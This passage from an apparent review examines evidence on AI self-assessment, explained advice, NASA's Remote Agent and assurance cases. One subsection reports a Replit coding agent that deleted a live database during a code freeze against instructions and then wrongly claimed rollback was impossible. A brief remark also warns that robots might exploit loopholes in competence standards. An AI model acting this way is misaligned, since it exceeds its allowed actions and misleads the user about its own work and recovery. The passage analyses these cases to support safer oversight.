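Israelsen and colleagues doubt that designers could list every important assumption. A complex robot may depend on a very large number of them, and checking them could take more computing power than the decision-making algorithm. Some violations also change the odds of success without deciding the outcome. For example, a badly planned delivery could still succeed if the gang's motorcycle broke down. FaMSeC avoids the need for a list by simulating the combined consequences of the assumptions, but if the simulation leaves out ice, the forecast would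 be wrong in the same way as if the check for ice were missing.

### DARPA's competency-aware programme

DARPA launched its four-year Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme in February 2019. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants AI to Tell You When It's Dumb* describes the goal as software that can model its own behaviour, remember past experiences and tell people when a task is beyond its abilities. Participating teams would eventually test their systems on military platforms.

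Israelsen and colleagues list four qualities that the programme asked teams to measure. Coverage means that the assessment includes everything that affects competence, and correctness means that it gets the effect of each influence right. Fidelity means that the assessment accurately predicts the level of competence, and reliability means that the machine maintains the level it reports. These measures applied to machines that did not use the reports to improve performance, so a team could do well on coverage, correctness and fidelity with a machine that was no more capable than before.

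BAE Systems and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed a system called MindfuL. In *Towards Trust and Transparency in Deep Learning Systems through Behavior Introspection* (2021), its lead designer, Allen, began with a neural network that chased a faster target in a simulated game. She sorted the network's internal activity into 12 strategies and developed a measure of its "commitment", which was significantly higher in games that the network won. Above a certain level of commitment, the network won every game.

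MindfuL then used similar ideas to predict the behaviour of a network that recognised obstacles in images. While the network runs, MindfuL compares the current surroundings with past experience and predicts the network's strategy and performance. Allen concludes that this increases trust, but the reported findings are about the networks' behaviour, not people's trust in them.

The engineering company Draper says the programme also supported its research with the University of Colorado Boulder on self-assessment. Several Draper engineers worked on the 2025 aircraft study, which DARPA partly funded. Israelsen and colleagues cite related work in which learning agents produced calibrated forecasts of success in noisy environments. These results support DARPA's technical aim of machines that can predict their own competence, at least in conditions like those tested, but provide much less evidence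 about the aim of turning machines into trusted partners.

### Making the robot more capable

None of the experiments with the truck, the grid or the aircraft tested whether a forecast makes a robot more capable. In FaMSeC, the robot uses its outcome assessment only to inform people, not to make its own decisions. The best-supported benefit of forecasts is better choice of missions. The evidence that they improve the timing of intervention is weaker.

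Other researchers have used self-assessment to guide a system's actions. Conlon and colleagues describe 2020 work in which a learning agent used its outcome assessment to decide when to explore and when to rely on what it already knew. They call the approach promising but note that it needs a small, well-defined model of the task. Israelsen and colleagues describe robots that learn when to ask for human help, and an underwater vehicle that diagnoses faults and reconfigures itself. In these systems, a forecast could raise performance by triggering a different action, such as switching to a spare sensor.

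To test this, researchers could use the "controller only" and "neither" arms of the earlier drone experiment, with a forecast in place of the explanation. They should score the robot on completed missions rather than on the accuracy of its forecasts. Israelsen and colleagues warn that a robot might otherwise learn to exploit loopholes in the standard of competence.

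## Large evaluations and pooled results on explained advice

The scouting, convoy and collapsed-building experiments had roughly 15 to 25 people per condition, so they could reliably detect only large effects. Researchers can detect smaller effects by running many studies within one programme or by pooling separate experiments. Most of the evidence from this larger-scale work concerns people who classify reviews, images or records with an AI's advice, and only a little concerns missions.

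### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA planned its explainable AI programme in 2015 and funded four years of research from 2017. *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) gives the goal as helping users understand, trust and manage AI systems. *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) states the aim for trust more carefully, saying that users should be able to "appropriately" trust the systems. In 2017, Gunning expected users to ask questions such as "When do you succeed?" and "When do you fail?"

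About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Of these, 10,800 worked through an experiment unsupervised, for example on a crowdsourcing website, and a researcher guided the other 1,900. Turek reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions to those that only gave them. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough. They helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases, but the mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse.

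Turek's slides contain no effect sizes and do not show how many studies support each conclusion, so readers cannot tell whether the benefit when the AI was wrong outweighed the extra mental effort. But the conclusions agree with the smaller experiments, in which explanations helped people work with a faulty scouting robot but did not help when a robot drove around a visible blockage.

Some of the programme's successes also differ from the benefit that designers promised. Radiologists who saw example images chosen to explain an algorithm's verdicts on collapsed lungs were better at predicting its verdicts than at diagnosing the condition. Understanding the algorithm is useful for testing it, but is not enough to make the diagnosis. In another project, a person with an explanation tool outperformed the automated systems of September 2020 at finding image classifiers that an attacker had tampered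 with. That ability helps developers before a mission but does not help operators during one.

A third project let people give a self-driving car written rules. Turek reports that this advice made the car safer and raised trust significantly more than explanations alone did. The human supplied the reason and the machine changed its behaviour, so the gain in safety is not evidence that self-explanation improves safety.

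### The Australian review of simulated missions

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five studies for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Four, including the RoboLeader convoy experiment, compared a basic display with one that added the agent's reasons and with fuller displays that also added predictions, uncertainty or other details. The fifth, by Stowers and colleagues, gave reasons even in its simplest display.

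The clearest results come from Mercado and colleagues, whose participants directed unmanned vehicles. An agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Participants saw the plans alone, with reasons such as vehicle speed and sensor coverage, or with both reasons and a statement of uncertainties, such as the effect of fog on speed.

| | Plans alone | With reasons | With reasons and uncertainty |
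|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 55% | 67% | 81% |

The figures for the plans alone are calculated from the increases that Bhaskara reports. Participants accepted more right recommendations and rejected more wrong ones, so a general rise or fall in trust cannot explain the improvement. If the agent were right half the time, correct decisions would rise from 65.5 per cent with the plans alone to 77 per cent with reasons and 85 per cent with reasons and uncertainty.

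Participants trusted the agent's decisions significantly more with the fullest display than with the plans alone. Adding only reasons to the plans improved participants' decisions but made no significant difference to their trust.

The other studies are less consistent. The table lists the four outcomes separately because a study that found a benefit for one often found none for another.

| Participants' task | Performance | Response time | Workload | Trust |
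|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing vehicle plans (Mercado) | Better with reasons; more wrong plans rejected with uncertainty | No difference | No difference | Higher with reasons and uncertainty |
| Choosing vehicle plans (Stowers) | Most right plans accepted with the fullest display, but no significance test reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Routing a convoy (Wright) | Fewer wrong suggestions accepted with reasons | No difference | No difference | No significant change from the basic display |
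| Routing soldiers (Wright) | Less fuel used with reasons, but more again with predictions | Longer in one of two experiments | Not reported | Not reported |
| Monitoring a squad vehicle (Selkowitz) | Not measured | Not reported | No difference | Higher with reasons and predictions, but not after uncertainty was added |

Even the fuel result is mixed, because it appeared in only one of two experiments and the displays did not affect battery use. Selkowitz and colleagues measured participants' awareness of the situation, not mission performance. Showing predictions improved their understanding of the vehicle's reasons and likely future, but also showing uncertainty did not improve it further.

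None of the three studies that measured workload found a difference, and Mercado's participants rejected more wrong plans with the fullest display than with any other. These results do not support Bhaskara's suggestion that too much information may overwhelm operators. The content of the extra information may matter more than its amount. A warning that fog could slow a vehicle identifies a possible problem with the plan, whereas operators who saw the age of RoboLeader's report still had to guess whether the hazard was there.

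The review also shows why counting the studies with positive results would be misleading. Researchers added different information at the same nominal level of transparency, so "high transparency" meant adding predictions in one study and information about uncertainty in another. At least three of the five studies share an author, Jessie Chen, who also developed the transparency model behind several of the displays. Bhaskara notes that the studies did not directly test whether explanations gave operators a more accurate understanding of the agent, which is supposed to be why performance improves.

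### Advice that people accept whether it is right or wrong

Large experiments outside mission simulators often seemed to show that explanations help people make better decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one test on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with explained advice, while the AI alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time. The advice helped people, but leaving the decisions to the AI would have been more accurate.

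Such a result proves little, because an explanation could have produced it merely by persuading people to follow the AI more often. Someone who followed the AI on a random 65 per cent of those reviews and judged the rest alone would also have scored about 74.6 per cent, according to the formula for an undiscerning operator.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer the law school questions described earlier. In each task, one group worked alone, another saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the others also saw explanations. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted the words or sentences that supported the AI's answer, and sometimes also those that supported the opposite one.

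On the beer reviews, the AI scored 84 per cent and people alone scored 82 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89 per cent, higher than either alone. Those who also saw an explanation of the answer scored 88 per cent, which was not significantly different. No type of explanation significantly improved on showing the AI's answer and confidence alone in any of the three tasks. With about 100 people in each group, the beer experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 2 percentage points, so a large benefit from explanations is unlikely.

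The confidence figure already helped indicate when the AI was likely to be wrong. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 beer reviews about which it was more confident, but on only 18 of the other 25. If people followed the AI on the more confident half and judged the rest themselves with 82 per cent accuracy, they would score 89 per cent overall. This calculation is rough, because people may find the same reviews difficult as the AI does, but it shows how the confidence figure alone could produce the whole gain.

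The average also concealed opposite effects. On the beer reviews, as on the law questions described earlier, explanations improved people's answers when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, because people became more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. On the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on those reviews, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned from these mistakes to rely on the AI less.

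This seems to contradict DARPA's finding that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. The results may differ because the explanations revealed different things. Highlighting the favourable words in a mostly negative review gives the reader a reason to accept the AI's wrong answer, whereas seeing the scouting robot's conflicting sensor readings gave participants a reason to doubt the robot.

Bansal and colleagues tried to produce the second effect by highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those items, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. To benefit from doubting the AI, they also had to find the right answer themselves.

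People's opinions of the advice improved more than their accuracy. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent found the AI's assistance helpful when it came with explanations that a person had written in this adaptive format, compared with 57 per cent when they saw only the AI's confidence. AIhub describes a study on matching academic papers with reviewers in which most participants found the highlighted explanations helpful and became more confident, but made statistically worse decisions. A preference for explained advice, such as DARPA found, is therefore weak evidence that the advice improves decisions.

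### Placebos and the cost of checking

If people respond partly to the presence of a reason, an empty (placebo) explanation should also affect them. Eiband and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used a prototype that gave nutrition advice with a real explanation, a placebo explanation or none. Participants reported similar levels of trust with placebo and real explanations. With about ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed quite a large difference, so it does not show that the two are equally persuasive.

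Explanations that increase trust do not always improve performance. Random heatmaps helped Lai and Tan's participants, but the AI in that study was much more accurate than they were. A placebo explanation that makes people follow an AI more often does not bring this gain when the AI is no better than its users.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues responded to the pessimistic findings. They argue that people decide whether to examine an explanation by weighing the effort against the likely benefit. In five studies with 731 participants, people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. Explanations that were harder to understand reduced it less, and higher payments for correct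 answers made people rely less on wrong advice.

In the earlier search drone example, knowing exactly which plans are wrong raises the success rate by 12 percentage points, so a perfect check of one plan saves 0.12 missions on average. An operator who would spend ten minutes to complete one more mission should therefore spend up to 72 seconds on such a check. If checking takes two minutes, it makes sense to accept the plan unread. An explanation that cuts the check to 30 seconds, perhaps by showing the wind forecast beside the latest reading, makes checking worthwhile.

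This account can explain why the results differ. A highlighted phrase doesn't save much work if the reader must still read the whole review to check whether the phrase is typical. A reader given an argument for one answer to a law question must still work through the other answers. The account also fits DARPA's finding that the task must be hard enough for explanations to help, because people can solve an easy task as quickly as they can check an explanation.

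However, easy checking helps only if the explanation contains the evidence that would expose the error. If the drone explains its route with a wind figure from an outdated forecast and omits the forecast's age, the operator can confirm in seconds that the route suits that wind, but this check won't reveal that the figure is outdated.

### Pooled experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate experiments by converting them to a common scale. The analyses described here use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. A *g* of 0.5 means one group scored, on average, half a standard deviation higher than the other.

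*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, selected from 5,126 that were screened. The analysis gives more weight to precise results and accounts for the fact that several comparisons often came from the same experiment.

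People with AI performed better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better alone, and adding the AI raised it by 0.46 when the person was better alone. Two experiments used the same interface and an AI that was 73 per cent accurate in both. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was less than the AI alone. On bird images, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was more than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement.

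Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly changed the results, and recommended that researchers give such features less attention. That recommendation goes further than the evidence, because the results with explanations and those without often come from different experiments, with different tasks, participants and AI systems. These differences can hide a small benefit. Vaccaro and colleagues also suspected that the effect of an explanation depends on the kind of AI, but they had too few experiments to test this.

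In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled experiments in which separate groups received the same kind of AI advice, either with or without explanations. This comparison covers 7,706 participants, and the full analysis draws on 33 studies from 27 articles. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, based on nine articles, found a similarly small effect that was not statistically significant.

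The effect may be even smaller. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The benefit was 0.28 standard deviations in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate was 0.07 and narrowly missed significance. Explanations that highlighted influential features had a small but significant benefit, while those that gave examples or described how a different input would change the answer did not. But the differences between these types were not significant, so the results do not show that one type works best.

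An effect of 0.09 standard deviations is hard to detect in a single experiment. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, as in one of Bansal's beer groups, the effect is about half a point. By the formula given earlier for trust scores, detecting it would take roughly 1,940 people in each of two groups. So although Bansal and colleagues found no significant benefit, their results are compatible with Haag's estimate.

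Most experiments in these analyses predate the wide use of language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. They found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

This is the most favourable pooled result for explanations, but it does not show that they caused the gain. The researchers tested many features separately without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe these analyses as exploratory. Experiments with explanations may have used better AI systems or more suitable tasks. The comparison is with people who had no AI, so part of the gain could come from following a capable system more often. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which may mean that some small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

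AI agents did most of the searching, screening and data extraction for this analysis. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A separate model's decisions matched 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions made from full papers, and it found no incorrect figures in its sample of extracted data. These results are encouraging, but the samples were small and different models may make the same mistakes.

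| Comparison | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Haag | *AutoAnalysis* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.52 (explained advice only) | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | Not tested | −0.35 |
| Effect of explanations | Not significant | +0.09 over unexplained advice | Associated with larger gains over people alone |

In Haag's results (first row), explained advice improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations over no advice, but by only 0.09 over the same kind of advice without an explanation. A developer who tested only the complete system against unaided people could credit the explanations with a gain that came mostly from the AI's answers.

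### What an average can hide

A small average effect could mean that explanations nearly always help a little, or that they help in some settings and harm in others. About half of the variation between Haag's results was beyond what chance would produce. After he removed five unusual results, that share fell to 15 per cent and the average hardly changed. This suggests that most explanations in these experiments had similarly small effects, although removing extreme results is bound to make the rest look more alike. Some of the five removed results might also come from the conditions in which explanations matter most.

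Opposite effects can also cancel within a single experiment. Suppose an AI is right 84 per cent of the time, and explanations raise people's accuracy by 1 percentage point when it is right but lower it by 5 points when it is wrong. Overall accuracy then rises by only 0.04 points. Because pooled accuracy counts all mistakes equally, it shows the explanations to be harmless only if the mistakes are equally serious, which they aren't if following wrong advice destroys the drone while rejecting right advice delays it by a few minutes.

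### From classification to missions that unfold over time

Haag included only classification tasks with right and wrong answers. He excluded experiments that gave explanations after one task to help people with the next, so his estimate doesn't show whether explanations speed up learning. It also doesn't cover decision time, workload or calibrated trust. Vaccaro and colleagues included a wider range of tasks, but about 85 per cent of the comparisons in their 2024 analysis involved choosing from a fixed set of options.

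In most classification experiments, a mistake on one item doesn't affect the next, but a mistake on a mission may leave the drone in the wrong valley with less charge. Suppose a mission succeeds only if the operator makes ten independent decisions correctly. At 95 per cent accuracy per decision, about 60 per cent of missions succeed. At 95.5 per cent, about 63 per cent do, so a benefit that looks trivial on single items could matter over a whole mission. The benefit is smaller if the operator can notice an early mistake and turn the drone round.

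The pooled gain in accuracy does not account for the harm from delay on a mission, which could outweigh the gain. Bansal's participants took about 17 seconds for each review and a minute for each law question, and nothing got worse while they read. On a mission, the harm from delay grows when one operator supervises several drones.

Bansal's participants also learned after every answer whether it was right, which gave them a chance to notice the AI's weaknesses. A drone operator may not find out for hours whether the hiker was in the area the drone skipped, and may never learn whether a rejected plan would have worked. Operators may therefore take much longer to discover which explanations deserve attention.

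However, explanations on a mission can contain information that the operator lacks. Highlighting in a review marks words the reader can already see, whereas a drone may report a gust or a failing battery that only its sensors have detected. This could explain why explanations improved decisions more in some of Bhaskara's studies than in the pooled classification experiments. There are too few mission studies, and their displays differ too much, to estimate the difference reliably.

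The division of work may matter even more. In most of the decision tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024, the person and the AI each answered the whole question, and the person usually made the final choice. On many missions, by contrast, the drone flies and searches while the operator sets priorities and handles exceptions. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of a task in advance, too few to show a reliable benefit. *AutoAnalysis* found that some division of labour was associated with better results than people achieved alone, and with better results than the better of the two achieved alone. In such a team, an explanation might help most by helping the operator recognise when to take over part of the task. Experiments in which people accept or reject a single answer do not test this.

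## Deployed systems and the evidence that assurance requires

In May 1999, ground controllers gave NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft its goals, and onboard software called Remote Agent decided how to meet them. Few of the pooled experiments tested this division of labour. NASA had launched Deep Space 1 to try out 12 new technologies, and its Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) jointly developed Remote Agent. Controllers usually send a spacecraft a detailed sequence of timed commands, but Remote Agent needed only goals, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

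### A spacecraft that diagnosed its hardware

*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the three main components of Remote Agent. A planner turned goals into a schedule of tasks, an executive turned tasks into commands, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone tracked the state of the hardware. Livingstone had a model of how each part of the spacecraft behaved when working and when broken. It noted every command and sensor reading, and accepted only combinations of component states that were consistent with both. For example, if the executive ordered a switch to open but a sensor still reported current, then the switch or the sensor must have failed. Livingstone then used the same model to find a repair or a workaround.

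Engineers simulated four faults during the flight. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) reports a correct response to each.

| Simulated fault | Remote Agent's response |
|---|---|
| Camera stuck on | Made a new plan that allowed for the camera's use of power |
| Electronics unit failed | Reactivated the unit |
| Sensor failed | Identified the sensor, not the device it measured, as faulty |
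| Thruster stuck off | Switched to another set of thrusters |

The spacecraft repaired itself in the way designers had promised, but engineers had chosen the faults in advance. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that engineers had also tested Livingstone on the ground with hundreds of the most likely failures. The flight therefore shows that diagnosis worked on faults that the model covered. There was no comparison without Livingstone, so the flight does not measure how much the diagnosis contributed.

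### A fault in the agent's own software

Less than 24 hours into the experiment, Remote Agent failed to turn off the ion engine. Its executive had stopped working, although telemetry showed that the rest of the software and the spacecraft were healthy.

Two tasks in the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other. Before going to sleep, a task checked a counter to see whether a new signal had arrived. If the signal arrived between the check and the sleep, the task missed it and slept anyway. The other task was waiting for a reply, so neither could continue. Programmers can prevent this kind of deadlock by making the check and the sleep a single step that nothing can interrupt.

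Livingstone could not have identified this fault because its model described the spacecraft's components but not the timing of the executive's code, so it had only a very partial model of itself.

In its press release, JPL gave Remote Agent much of the credit for the diagnosis, stating that the software "provided all the clues" and quoting the computer scientist Nicola Muscettola as saying that it supplied a list of possible reasons for the bug. Nayak and colleagues mention no such list in their technical account. The team itself made the diagnosis, using helpful data from Remote Agent. They collected information from the spacecraft with the executive's low-level commands, stopped the experiment, and traced the deadlock to the code by late Tuesday afternoon.

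The team wrote a patch and designed a new six-hour test, which it built and tried on the ground overnight. Deep Space 1's managers accepted the test but rejected the patch because it had not been tested enough. They judged that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours, and the team prepared a procedure in case it did.

The new test ran on Friday and exposed another problem. A sensor value was lost on its way to Remote Agent, so the agent's estimate of the ion engine's state was wrong. The error was harmless. Bernard and colleagues note that sending the values repeatedly would have prevented it, but the team had considered this beyond the scope of the experiment.

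Despite the deadlock and the lost value, Remote Agent met 100 per cent of its validation objectives over the two flights combined. The objectives were abilities to demonstrate, such as making a new plan after a failure. None of the objectives specified how often Remote Agent had to work without human help.

### Why ground tests missed the deadlock

The bug appeared on the first flight, although, according to Muscettola, the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it. If conditions in flight had been the same as on Earth, those runs would have implied, with 95 per cent confidence, that the bug affected fewer than 1 run in 1,000.

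The deadlock in flight may have been bad luck, but the flight also differed from the ground runs. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that such errors depend on the exact order in which a processor switches between tasks, which is highly sensitive to the operating system and to whatever other tasks are running. Testers had not anticipated the conditions that caused the deadlock.

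The same group had found a nearly identical error two years earlier with a model checker, a program that examines every order in which tasks can run in a simplified model of the software. In 1997 they reduced about 3,000 lines of the executive's code to a 500-line model. The checker found five errors, and the developers acknowledged that testing would probably have missed them. One was the same mistake that later caused the deadlock, but the faulty flight code was in a different part of the executive, written after the study ended.

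After the flight, the group tried to find the deadlock without being told where it was. Some members inspected the code on a Friday afternoon and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others modelled those lines, and by Sunday the model checker had found the deadlock. However, the group knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and several people recognised the pattern from 1997. These hints make the earlier study better evidence that model checking can find unknown faults.

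When a model checker finds an error, it also produces the steps that lead to the error, so engineers can replay them. In this case, an outside tool could explain a fault that Remote Agent's own diagnosis program could not represent. But the result depends on the model. The 1997 model took about 12 person-weeks to build, and the group acknowledged that it might have left out some errors when it simplified the code.

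### Why pilots trust a system that takes over their aircraft

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) shows that people can trust a machine that does not explain each action. Niedober et al. (2014) describe how it locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, projects the flight path, and compares that path with a profile of the ground. If a collision is imminent, it flies the aircraft clear at the last second and returns control to the pilot. The pilot may be unconscious and unable to use an explanation, and even a conscious pilot has almost no time to read one.

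Lyons and colleagues (2016), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, studied what led test pilots to trust the system. The pilots' trust depended on the system avoiding nuisance activations, in which it takes over when the pilot is in no danger. Trust also depended on recovery manoeuvres that matched how pilots preferred to fly, and on training that let them see and verify the system's reliability.

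Nuisance activations matter so much because real emergencies are rare. Suppose 1 flight in 100,000 would hit the ground without help, and the system takes over unnecessarily on 1 flight in 1,000. Pilots would then experience 100 nuisance activations for every aircraft saved. Some might switch the system off and lose its protection. Reducing unnecessary activations to 1 flight in 100,000 would mean one for every aircraft saved.

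Ho and colleagues later interviewed F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017). Pilots generally trusted the system but remained somewhat sceptical, and its record of saving lives contributed to their trust. These field studies cover real users of a working system, but they cannot separate the effect of that record from those of training, design and reputation.

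Pilots' understanding of the system still matters. A pilot who knows that Auto-GCAS compares the flight path with a terrain map can see why it would not prevent a collision with another aircraft. Training can teach this before the flight, when there is time to ask questions.

A recorded save is also much closer to a measure of mission performance than a trust score is. Investigators need the flight data to confirm a save, because an alert pilot might have pulled up a moment later anyway. They can be more confident if the data show that the pilot was unconscious or did nothing to recover.

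### A coding agent's account of a deleted database

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported on X that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database during a code freeze, when he had told it to make no changes.

The agent reported that it had deleted the data without permission, and Lemkin could confirm this from the missing records. It also reported that it had "panicked", but nothing in the public record shows that this explanation describes the process that caused the deletion. The tests of faithfulness showed that a language model can generate a plausible reason that does not match the cause of its behaviour.

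The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data by rolling the database back to an earlier version. He tried, and the rollback worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have abandoned recoverable data. The agent's frank admission of the deletion did not show whether its advice about recovery was right.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced changes, including automatic separation of development databases from live ones. That separation prevents an agent working on a test version from deleting live data, however well or badly the agent explains itself.

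### How engineers build an assurance case

Remote Agent's clean ground tests and the Replit agent's confident advice both supported conclusions that proved wrong. An assurance case makes such conclusions easier to challenge by stating what the developers claim, under what conditions, and why the evidence supports it. The table gives a simplified case for the search drone.

| Part of the case | Search drone |
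|---|---|
| Claim | The drone returns safely from at least 999 of every 1,000 searches |
| Operating conditions | Wind below 10 metres per second, no ice, and no flight beyond 6 kilometres from base |
| Evidence | The proof of safe return, battery tests, and 3,000 flights in these conditions without a loss |
| Argument | The proof covers the decision to turn back, and the tests and flights cover faults in the equipment |
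| Doubts | Ice may form unnoticed, and a faulty gauge may overstate the battery's charge |

Developers have to answer each doubt or narrow the claim. They could fit a separately wired voltmeter to check the gauge, and forbid flights in freezing cloud if they cannot detect ice reliably. A reviewer could still object that all 3,000 flights took place in summer.

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) recommend this approach in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a report for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US government. They argue that testers cannot try even a representative sample of the situations a complex autonomous system may encounter. The possible combinations of inputs, memory, mission and action are too numerous, and nobody knows how often each will occur in use.

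Even if testers could sample those situations fairly, they could not feasibly demonstrate very low failure rates by testing alone. Sparrow and colleagues point out that the military fields systems containing explosives after analyses put the chance of a catastrophic failure below 1 in a million. Demonstrating this with 95 per cent confidence through testing alone would take about 3 million trials without a failure. Aviation typically requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To demonstrate that rate with the same confidence, a single aircraft would have to fly continuously for more than 340,000 years without such a failure.

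Developers can learn more from a limited number of tests if they understand the system's structure. Remote Agent's planner might have needed to make a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in its two-day mission. Its developers identified 25 times at which the form of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at, near or between them, which revealed two new bugs. They also calculated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5 per cent of possible start times, so they prepared a procedure for that case.

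The operating conditions assumed in an assurance case can also be wrong. Earlier tests of the planner had assumed that the spacecraft would take no more than 20 minutes to turn, but real turns could take over an hour. A planner that passed all those tests could still run out of time in flight.

### Where a self-explanation can help

A self-explanation can help developers diagnose a fault before they release a system. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of an operator who misses a threat that a radar system should have flagged. The radar may have failed to detect the threat, the software may have misidentified it or classified it as not needing a warning, or the warning may have been badly presented. The operator may also have overlooked a good warning. Each cause needs a different repair, but a test that records only that the operator missed the threat cannot distinguish them.

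The same problem arises after an accident. In March 2018, an Uber test car operating in autonomous mode killed a pedestrian. Before the official investigation had finished, Sparrow and colleagues listed several possible causes. The car might have mistaken the pedestrian for a harmless object, misjudged her position, or predicted that she would be out of the way in time. It might also have recognised the danger but left the response to the driver. They concluded that investigators would need to know what the car's model of the world contained before, during and after the collision. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

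An explanation can direct investigators to the relevant part of a long record, but they still have to check it against that record and against what happened. Developers should therefore store sensor readings, decisions and commands separately from the explanations, so that investigators have a record to check the explanations against.

Even a complete record of the system's reasoning may omit the cause of a failure. Sparrow and colleagues distinguish a world model that is wrong from one that is incomplete. For example, a self-driving car may brake badly on ice because its model does not include temperature or recent weather. The car's explanation of its braking decision could be entirely true without mentioning the ice. To find the cause, engineers would have to notice that the accidents happened on cold days.

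During a mission, a self-explanation can also serve as a warning if the operator understands it in time. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) examines a hypothetical system that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. A recommendation that takes too long to understand loses its benefit. If this happens repeatedly, a controller may start to ignore the system or follow its recommendations without understanding them.

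Whatever explanations are used for, only a record of outcomes can show how often the system succeeds. An assurance case can cite explanations as evidence that engineers can find faults if someone has tested how often the explanations identify the right cause. The case needs separate evidence that few dangerous faults remain.

### Machines that check whether their certificate still applies

Certification is an independent body's decision that a system complies with the relevant rules. It is a legal judgement that the risk is acceptable, and it does not guarantee safety. Fisher, Collins and colleagues point out in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that this decision rests on assumptions that may stop being true as parts wear out and the surroundings change. They propose that the system itself monitor whether it is still operating within the limits the regulator approved.

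They call this self-certification, but they do not expect a machine to approve itself for new conditions. Their design combines a "self model", which describes the machine's parts and how they should behave, with a "safety model", which describes the assumptions and limits in its safety case. For example, the self model may specify that a sensor sends 20 readings per second. If the rate falls to 10, the system can identify the sensor as faulty, notify the operator, and change the mission or rely on other sensors. A sensor that sends wrong readings at the right rate is harder to detect.

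Checking some of the written operating conditions during the mission would be a useful addition to an assurance case. Such checks could also have helped Remote Agent. A monitor that checked for a command to stop the engine by a certain time would have raised an alarm when none came, even without any information about deadlocks. It would have had to run separately from the executive, since a check inside the blocked code could have stopped too.

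Fisher and colleagues also want a separate "rational agent" to make the system's main decisions. This agent would have to be able to explain why it chose one option over another. They argue that its reasoning would be explicit enough for engineers to prove mathematically that it will always make the correct decision.

A drone with a proof of safe return could still crash if the proof relied on wrong information about the wind. Fisher and colleagues accept that nobody can model the real world exactly in a finite description, so the model used in a proof is likely to be wrong in some way. They therefore recommend combining proofs with testing and with monitoring during use.

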